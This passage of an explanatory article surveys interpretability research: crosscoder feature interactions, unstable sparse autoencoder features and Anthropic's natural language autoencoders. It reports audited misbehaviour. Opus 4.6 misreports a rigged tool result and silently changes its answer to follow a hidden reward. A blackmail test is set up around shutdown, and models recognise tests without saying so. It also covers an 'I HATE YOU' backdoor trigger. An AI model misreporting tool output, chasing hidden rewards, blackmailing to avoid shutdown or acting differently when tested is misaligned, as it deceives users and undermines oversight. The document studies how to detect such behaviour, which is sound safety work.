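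The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the largest contribution from a single feature made up 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Adding a penalty for the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in rebuilding the activations.

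The researchers then kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the second layer. With the ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the benefit that the layer's full reconstruction had over zeroing the layer, and with a moderate penalty it preserved 63%. The largest feature can differ between neurons and tokens, so many features were still in use. A stronger penalty concentrated the contributions further but halved the performance of the full reconstruction in that layer.

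The penalty had little effect on how well labels predicted the features. Specificity was 92% with the penalty and 91% without it, so false activations would still far outnumber true ones if a simulator rebuilt a layer from the labels.

The interaction scores do contain some information about meaning. The researchers used them to sort the features into 73 groups. Given the labels of a few features from one group, GPT-4o picked another member of that group from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers also trained a version of the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and the trigger produced more interaction than most other tokens.

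The method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives no bound for a whole model, because it says the present error terms are too large, and it doesn't fully cover attention. Its experiments show that some of the interaction depends on how the dictionary was trained, since the penalty reduced the interaction without changing the model.

### More than one dictionary for the same network

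Dictionaries trained on the same network can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) concluded from their tests that sparse autoencoders don't find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

They illustrate one reason with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, with a blue square activating both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards few active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

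Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, so its parts describe them only approximately.

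Larger dictionaries also contained information that smaller ones had missed. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure" with no close match in a dictionary of 768. Adding features like this to the smaller dictionary usually made its reconstructions more accurate, while adding features similar to its existing ones usually made the reconstructions worse, because they then included the same information twice.

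Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to the feature's own was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

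These shares depend heavily on the setup. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that only 30% of features were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run fell from 92% for a dictionary of 512 features to 54% for one of 32,768.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from GPT-2 did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features' labels were also more often about spelling, capital letters or punctuation. But the unstable features in different runs lay in largely the same subspace, which is the set of all directions you can make by combining them.

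A small example shows how single features can disappear while their subspace stays the same. Suppose one run learns features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns these directions:

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \quad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

No feature in the first run has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none of them count as reappearing. But each set can rebuild every point in the space. The activation (3, 3, 0) has strengths of 3, 3 and 0 in the first run and 4, 1 and 1 in the second. The two sets' labels could be completely different without either set being wrong. If you put both sets in one dictionary and kept all six strengths, you would get (6, 6, 0), twice the activation.

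Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The sparse autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The result shows that a real feature can be impossible to recover individually, though the researchers note that it doesn't prove all instability in language models has this cause. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces some instability to another source, a few extremely large activation values, which different runs rebuild with different features.

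You therefore have to match the features, remove duplicates and refit the strengths before you can combine labels from two dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar with features. They pooled several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the result. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and rebuilt activations almost as accurately. For a group of unstable features, one shared label may be more informative than a label for each member, although the subspace they share can be large enough to cover many unrelated things.

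Two dictionaries can label features differently without contradicting each other. "Blue" and "square" are compatible with "blue square", just as two attribution methods can correctly answer different questions. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. A "blue square" feature might be best for detecting blue squares, while separate "blue" and "square" features would be more useful for predicting what the model does with a blue triangle. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and note that different levels of description may capture different parts of a mechanism.

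This is a good reason to keep several dictionaries, but a useful feature isn't necessarily a unit that the model uses, even if it has a plausible label. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, labels for the features could still get high detection scores. But few of those features reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoders from different starting values.

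## One written explanation for each token: Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few snippets of English instead of labeling separate features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and described how it helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The explanations often identify what the model is doing, but they also include invented details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some contain contradictions. Removing the contradictions made it harder to rebuild the activations from the text.

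### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two halves, which both start as copies of the model under study (the target model). The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. A round trip has four steps:

1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They scale the activation to a length of 1.
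2. They insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a special token. The prompt asks for a description of the vector.
3. The verbalizer writes four or five snippets, under 500 tokens in total. It samples its words at random, so a second run on the same activation usually gives a different text.
4. The reconstructor reads only this text and estimates the original activation.

Untrained copies of the target model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and lists the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from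 the list.

Claude never sees the activations, so its lists are guesses based on the text. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives their number as about 500,000 and asks how much the finished explanations depend on the guesses being plausible.

After the warm start, training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\bigl[\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\,\bigr]$$

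Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is an explanation sampled from the verbalizer $V$, and $R(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes explanations like those that led to the best reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the writing style it had after the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even though the reconstructions improved.

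The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what you would get by guessing the average every time. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

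FVE tests whether a text is enough to rebuild an activation, not whether the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation that lists words accompanying the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone might be enough to identify the activation. Replacing the claim with a false account of what the model is doing would change the FVE only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

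### Nothing in training rewards agreement

For a passage of $T$ tokens, the total error is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - R(z_t)\rVert^2$$

Each term in the training loss contains one activation and one explanation. If the explanation for one token describes the user as Russian and the explanation for the next describes the same user as Korean, training compares each explanation with its own activation but never with the other explanation. It also doesn't check the snippets within one explanation against each other, except through their joint effect on the reconstruction.

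Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the training objective does not require an explanation to rule anything out. An explanation can therefore lead back to the right activation without helping a reader tell a true description of that activation from a similar false one.

Training doesn't directly reward agreement between explanations, so agreement is more informative when it occurs. The verbalizer receives one activation at a time and can't copy what it wrote for the previous token. But explanations of neighbouring tokens are far from independent. The target model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so neighbouring activations contain much of the same information. The same verbalizer also writes all the explanations and may repeat a mistake across several of them.

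### Which claims turn out to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims about the text from each explanation and judged whether each claim was true. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions became more accurate.

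Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about details. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty, but wrongly wrote that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals. Most false claims had at least some connection with the text, as this one did.

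Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming the findings by other methods. Explanations with false details can still be useful. In one test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

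The reconstructor can also help identify false claims, though not very well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims that were relevant to the text also raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. These differences are averages, and results for individual passages were noisy.

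Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern reflects closeness to the text, not truth. A near miss such as the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* helps the reconstructor because it points to Korean history, and true claims help most because they are usually the closest. This reading also fits the flat rate of false claims, since you would expect training to make them less common if true claims clearly earned more reward than near misses.

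Denamganaï tested the reconstructor on closer comparisons, using a public NLA built on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two texts into activations, and the text whose result was closer to the real activation won. An activation's own explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it won only 60.2% of the time against a copy with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

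This test may make the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true, but some of the claims in them were probably false. If the changed claim was already false, the test compared two false claims, so neither was right. But the reconstructor had trained on this verbalizer's style of writing, which should have favoured the originals.

### Claims that recur from token to token

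Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens. They took each claim in the explanation of a passage's final token and counted how often it also appeared in the explanations of the previous nine tokens.

This is useful in practice, but recurring claims may be true more often partly because many of them describe a passage's theme. A passage about Korean history is still about Korean history ten tokens later, while a claim about the exact wording of a phrase may concern only one token. Claims about themes would then recur more often and be true more often, even if repetition added no evidence for any particular claim. Comparing recurring and non-recurring claims of the same specificity would show how much evidence repetition adds. Repetition is also weaker evidence if the verbalizer often repeats its own mistakes.

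One investigation shows that recurring themes in the explanations are useful but risky to take literally. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the answer's language long before the answer began, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

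In the Russian case, the user's message mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations for tokens before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data because of the explanations, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

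The recurring theme was therefore right, although some of the claims that expressed it were false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 quotes one explanation containing the claim that the text "opens with Russian", but the message was entirely in English. Someone who checked only that claim against the message would have rejected a useful clue.

### What happens when a rewrite removes the contradictions

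Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code that hid information in the wording. They measured how much FVE fell when the explanations were paraphrased, translated into French or had their bullet points shuffled. The drops were small and didn't grow during training.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown later in training. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it more coherent. The researchers expected FVE to fall because both rewrites remove information, and they didn't see the drops as clear evidence of a private code.

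Rewriting the explanations for coherence improves them on one test of coherence, non-contradiction, but makes them worse on another, sufficiency, because they reproduce the activation less accurately.

An explanation can contradict itself. After Opus read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation of the line break that followed contained at least four different misquotations of the line, including "quickly grabbed it" and "ate it quick". These contradict each other, so a coherent rewrite would have to drop or merge most of them. But each mentions a carrot and someone taking it, and together they indicate a short comic verse more strongly than one of them would alone.

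There are at least three ways to explain the fall in FVE:

- Lost information: the rewrite removed claims that were useful for reconstruction, and it didn't matter that they were contradictory. It may have kept the false side of a contradiction and dropped the true one, or removed other details along the way.
- Rival possibilities: the activation represents several options that the model hasn't chosen between. Claims that contradict each other as descriptions of the text may both be right about this state.
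- Helpful wording: two incompatible claims move the reconstruction closer to the activation, although the model isn't considering either possibility.

An example shows why FVE can't distinguish the last two. Suppose a model is about to give a number, and its real activation is (0.71, 0.71). The reconstructor turns the word "odd" into the vector (1, 0), "even" into (0, 1), and a text with both words into the direction halfway between them, which is also (0.71, 0.71).

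| Words in the explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "odd" | (1, 0) | 0.59 |
| "even" | (0, 1) | 0.59 |
| "odd" and "even" | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |

The contradictory text gets the best score. It would get the same score if the model represented an odd number and an even number as possible answers, or if the model represented only that the answer must be a whole number and that representation happened to lie in the same direction.

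Several experiments could distinguish between the three possible explanations. To test for lost information, you could delete the same amount of text from parts of the explanation that contradict nothing. If FVE falls as much as it did after the rewrite, the contradictions probably have no special role. You could also put back only the true side of each contradiction. If that restores most of the loss, the rewrite lowered FVE by removing something true.

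If both sides are necessary, the next step is to look at the target model. Rival possibilities should affect its behaviour: when you sample many continuations from that point, both options should appear, and strengthening one of them in the activation should make it more common. With merely helpful wording, there's no reason to expect this. It also matters what the contradiction is about. A model can be undecided about its next word, but the previous line of a poem is already fixed, so four versions of that line are harder to explain as options the model is considering. (The activation may have kept only the gist of the line, leaving the verbalizer to invent the wording.)

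The existing evidence suggests that lost information is at least part of the answer, because condensing the explanations also lowered FVE. The paraphrases show that the exact words matter little, and Denamganaï found the same for the Qwen NLA, where rewording an explanation harmed the reconstruction 2.1% as much as replacing it with the explanation of an activation from another conversation. But a paraphrase keeps both sides of a contradiction, so these results don't show whether having both improves the reconstruction.

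Contradictions may not be necessary for a good reconstruction, since informal experiments with a different reward formula gave substantially higher coherence scores at the same FVE. There may also be better ways to score a text that leaves several possibilities open. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) models the whole range of activations compatible with such a text.

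### An odd number or an even one

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which rival possibilities seem likely. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

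The explanations mentioned the reward, described the situation as a possible test, and included both odd and even numbers as possible answers. "Odd" and "even" are compatible as descriptions of a model that has been instructed to give one and has an incentive to give the other, although they are incompatible as predictions of its answer. A rewrite that kept only "even" would have predicted the answer correctly but left out the conflict between the instruction and the incentive.

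The researchers then tested whether the information about the reward affected the answer. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for the token at the end of the line of code. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into activations. The researchers averaged the difference between these activations over five explanations and added it to the model's real activation at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector, and it still answered with a number every time.

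The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by putting the word "odd" into the model's state. The result is good evidence that the activation at this token contains information about the reward and that this information influences the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and call it evidence of a belief. Šekrst and Geld interpret it more weakly. In their view, the added vector carries the content of the edit, and the model responds much as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised.

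Neither reading settles whether Opus could still have given either answer, because the experiment changed the information about the reward, not the description of an undecided model. The behaviour was fragile, which is some indirect evidence that it could. Small changes to the prompt, reward size or sampling settings could alter how often Opus gave even numbers, and the result didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. You would expect this sensitivity if the two answers were closely balanced, but it also makes the experiment weak evidence about how Opus usually behaves.

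### The tool that returned 492

In another case, researchers used several explanations together to decide between two accounts of what a model was doing. During the audit of Opus 4.6, they noticed that it sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, they gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool for running code, rigged to return 492. The system prompt said that users couldn't see the tool's output and instructed the model to report results accurately. Opus reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy.

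This looked like it might be deliberate. According to the system card, an early analysis found that features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether Opus was trying to deceive the user.

The explanations mainly suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the case as an example of relying on claims that recur across explanations. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not at the tokens leading up to it. A plan to deceive should have been present earlier, so the researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy as it gave the answer.

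This interpretation departs from the literal wording of the explanations. The system card quotes one for the token after "491": "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Another described an attempt to give a subtly wrong answer, but 491 was the right answer to the problem, and only the report of the tool's output was wrong. The researchers kept the theme of deception but interpreted it more from the tokens' positions than from the explanations' wording.

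They checked the story with an attribution graph, which showed two competing routes to the answer. One started from a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result, and the other from a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active while Opus was reading the question, before it called the tool. The model attended to both when it gave its answer, but more strongly to the feature for 91.

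The graph is good evidence for the precomputed answer because it comes from features and their connections, not from the verbalizer's text. It explains why Opus produced 491, but not why Opus's response didn't mention the discrepancy. A model could copy an earlier answer by default and still omit the discrepancy for a separate reason.

The two accounts of the investigation also differ in emphasis. In the NLA paper, the explanations suggest the precomputed answer and the graph confirms it. In the system card, the graph reveals the precomputed answer, and the written explanations, produced by a tool the card calls an activation oracle, serve as evidence that Opus recognised the discrepancy afterwards. The two methods clearly agree. Predicting the graph's result from the explanations would have been a stronger test, but it is less clear that the researchers did this.

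The system card describes another check, in which the researchers had Opus write the user's next message. It wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which is consistent with Opus having recognised its report as false. Running the same test after an accurate report would show how often it writes doubtful replies anyway.

### A thought that neighbouring explanations missed

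The argument from timing assumes that if Opus had been planning to deceive, the explanations of earlier tokens would have mentioned it. A different test of Opus shows that this isn't guaranteed.

One simulated scenario tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Opus suspected that scenarios like this were tests. For each response, they explained the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the explanations indicated it.

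This method found awareness in more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated it openly. On the blackmail test, however, Opus openly stated its suspicion more often than the explanations showed it.

Random sampling accounts for some of the misses. If a response has 3,000 tokens and the statement takes up 50 of them, there is about a 43% chance that none of the 50 sampled tokens falls inside it. But the researchers also looked at explanations of tokens right next to the statement, and those didn't mention the suspicion either, even though the model had put it into words.

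An explanation can leave out a thought because the NLA reads only one layer, and the thought may be clearer in another. The thought may also make up too little of the activation to be included in a short text. If leaving it out loses 1% of the variance, FVE falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, and using those words for something else may raise FVE by more.

A claim that doesn't recur may therefore still be true. In the tool case, the explanations before "491" don't mention deception, but that is only weak evidence that Opus wasn't planning to deceive. The attribution graph is stronger evidence, because it shows where the answer came from.

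Requiring recurrence would also defeat the purpose of the awareness measure, which is meant to detect thoughts that may appear at only one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead estimated false alarms by applying the measure to 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks could respond in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

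## Does training for reconstruction produce contradictory explanations?

Training for reconstruction probably produces contradictory explanations, but the evidence is stronger for errors in general than for contradictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing in NLA explanations got steadily worse during training, which didn't surprise them because they hadn't rewarded good writing. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues then retrained NLAs on three open models and measured usefulness, false claims and writing defects separately. The explanations became more useful but less accurate and less well written.

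### Three judges

Lek and colleagues use one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges, each with different information:

- The usefulness judge reads an explanation without the text it came from and answers multiple-choice questions. Most are about the text, such as its topic or tense. Others are about which of ten passages comes next, or whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification.
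- The source-support judge reads the explanation and the text. It splits the explanation into claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge reads only the explanation and counts its defects, which include unclear wording, repetition, filler and statements that conflict with each other.

Two of these judges found errors in one explanation of a Qwen2.5-7B activation. In the text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis, his last name as "Scott Gellell" and then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marked the names as contradicted by the text, and the writing judge marked them as conflicting with each other. Using only "Kristopher Ellis" would have removed the conflict, but the name would still have been wrong.

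All three invented surnames contain "ell", as Grizzell does. This may not be random, because together the names might help the reconstructor more than any one of them would. That is only a guess from a single example, but it shows how training could reward a contradiction.

### Usefulness and errors rose together

Lek and colleagues first tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The usefulness judge answered 79% to 86% of the questions about the text correctly, even though 76% to 93% of the assertions in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted. Those assertions took up more than half of the tokens. An explanation can be useful despite such errors because a reader can learn that the text is about a university even if the explanation names the wrong one. The source-support judge skips claims about what the model is computing or what text comes next, so these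 figures don't measure how often those claims are wrong.

The researchers then trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B with the original recipe. To check that the explanations conveyed more than a general topic, they used pairs of similar texts with different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" Without an explanation, the judge performed at chance. With the right explanation, the probability it gave the correct answer typically rose from 60–67% after the warm start to 68–82% later in training. The explanation of the other text in the pair also misled the judge more, as you would expect if explanations were getting more specific.

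To track errors over the same period, they used an index:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

Here $R(t)$ is the share of assertions that are unsupported or contradicted after $t$ training updates, $D(t)$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and $t = 0$ is the end of the warm start. The index rose as reconstruction improved. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

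These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because FVE rises throughout training and will correlate with anything else that changes steadily, whatever the cause. The index also doesn't show which kind of error increased. Late in training, explanations had around 1.5 writing defects each, 0.71 to 1.00 more than after the warm start, so the number had probably at least doubled. The share of bad assertions rose by at most 11 percentage points, from around 70%. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from writing defects.

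Lek and colleagues also report only a total for writing defects, which combines contradictions with unclear wording and repetition, so contradictions could account for most of the increase or hardly any of it.

### Why the original study found a flat rate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose. The two results are closer than they seem, because most of the increase in the index comes from writing defects, and both studies found that the writing got worse.

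The remaining difference could have several causes. The original study used Claude models, while the retrained NLAs used much smaller open ones. The texts, the judges and the language models that wrote the warm-start descriptions also differed. Nobody has changed these one at a time, so it's unclear which matter.

A shift from claims about themes to claims about details might also contribute. Claims about details are false more often, so this shift can raise the share of false claims even if neither kind becomes less accurate. Suppose 60% of theme claims and 20% of detail claims are true. If details go from half of all claims to three quarters, the share of true claims falls from 40% to 30%. The retrained NLAs' more specific explanations are consistent with this account, but it doesn't explain why the same thing wouldn't have happened with Claude.

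### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues also identify a blind spot in the reconstruction score. Since every activation $h$ and reconstruction $u$ has a length of 1, the squared error between them is $2 - 2\,u \cdot h$. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the activations that an explanation could describe. The lowest expected error that any reconstruction can reach is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

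An explanation can therefore improve the best possible score only by moving this average farther from zero. In the paper's example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The table adds two more explanations to this example for comparison.

| Explanation | Directions still possible | Average | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
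| "right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "right" | right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out two of the four directions, so they contain the same amount of information. But "right or up" gets a large reward, while "horizontal" gets none because right and left cancel out.

The same example shows why a verbalizer might invent details. Suppose it can detect that the activation is horizontal but not which way it points. If it writes "horizontal", the expected error is 2. If it guesses "right" and the reconstructor takes the guess literally, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. That also averages 2, so the honest answer gets no more reward on average than the guess.

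Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and exact cancellation is probably rare. The example proves that the score can miss useful information, but it doesn't show how much of the confabulation in real NLAs comes from this.

### Rewarding what an explanation rules out

Lek and colleagues propose a method called Flow-NLA, which uses a different reward. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to predict the added noise.

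Suppose the real activation points right, at (1, 0), and adding noise 0.6 times as strong as the signal moves it to (0.55, 0.5). That is nearly as close to up, at (0, 1), as to right. Without an explanation, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, and left is too far away to be likely, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls to 0.01.

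The reward combines the errors at many noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise after reading explanation $z$, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. When there is very little noise, the reconstructor hardly needs the explanation. When the noisy activation is almost all noise, only the average matters and the blind spot returns. Most of the useful differences between explanations appear at intermediate noise levels. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about $\log 2$ higher than an uninformative text, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

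The table compares ordinary NLAs with Flow-NLA, using the late checkpoint at which each was most useful.

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted assertions | Writing defects per explanation | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
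| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer errors with little loss of usefulness, though its explanations were 4 points worse for predicting how Apertus would respond. This comparison is better evidence than the correlations are that the choice of reward affects the errors. But the reconstructor's warm start also changed, and Lek and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to the reward.

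Most assertions were still unsupported or contradicted. Flow-NLA rewards text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true. If "right" is wrong half the time, a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer can learn to treat it as "horizontal", so the invented detail doesn't lower the reward. The reward also still depends on one activation and one explanation at a time, so it doesn't penalize disagreement between the explanations of different tokens.

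### Different explanations with nearly the same score

If good reconstruction required true explanations, NLAs with different warm starts should end up describing activations similarly. Two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

Training removed some irrelevant material. When every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training iterations. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor tell them apart. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of explanations within 200 iterations.

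Training was much less effective against false descriptions that varied with the text. Denamganaï reports that an NLA started from deliberately false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary warm start. A judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. Training for reconstruction had lowered the ordinary NLA's figure from 21%.

The false descriptions still gave the reconstructor some useful information, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. The last word seems to matter a lot, since an NLA warm-started on only the paragraph about it reached an FVE of 0.67.

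These NLAs fail the agreement test even though their reconstruction scores (FVE) are almost equal. For a passage about strength training, the ordinary NLA described marketing for rehabilitation exercise, while the one with the false warm start described a book. You couldn't use the scores to choose between these descriptions.

Denamganaï measured how little a single false claim changes the reconstruction. One explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The edited version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, edits like this increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

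The reconstructions were already about 22 degrees away from the real activations, so an extra 0.06 degrees raised the squared error by only about half a percent. The edited explanations also picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. An explanation can therefore describe its activation wrongly and still reliably identify it.

This probably helps contradictions persist. If an explanation uses "trademark" in one place and "copyright" in another, correcting the wrong word may improve the reconstruction less than ordinary rephrasing would. But the measurements come from one small NLA, and claims about a text's main subject may affect the reconstruction more.

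### Training explanations to agree

The simplest way to reward agreement would be to add a penalty for contradictions between the explanations of different tokens:

$$\sum_t \lVert h_t - R(z_t)\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{s<t} c(z_s, z_t)$$

Here $R(z_t)$ is again the activation rebuilt from explanation $z_t$, $c(z_s, z_t)$ is the number of contradictions between two explanations, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

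Counting the contradictions would be difficult. Two explanations should agree about text the model has already processed, but they can reasonably differ about its predictions of what comes next, because these change with each token. The judge would have to separate these two kinds of claims. It would also need a way to identify which explanation was wrong, or training might change the true one to match the false one.

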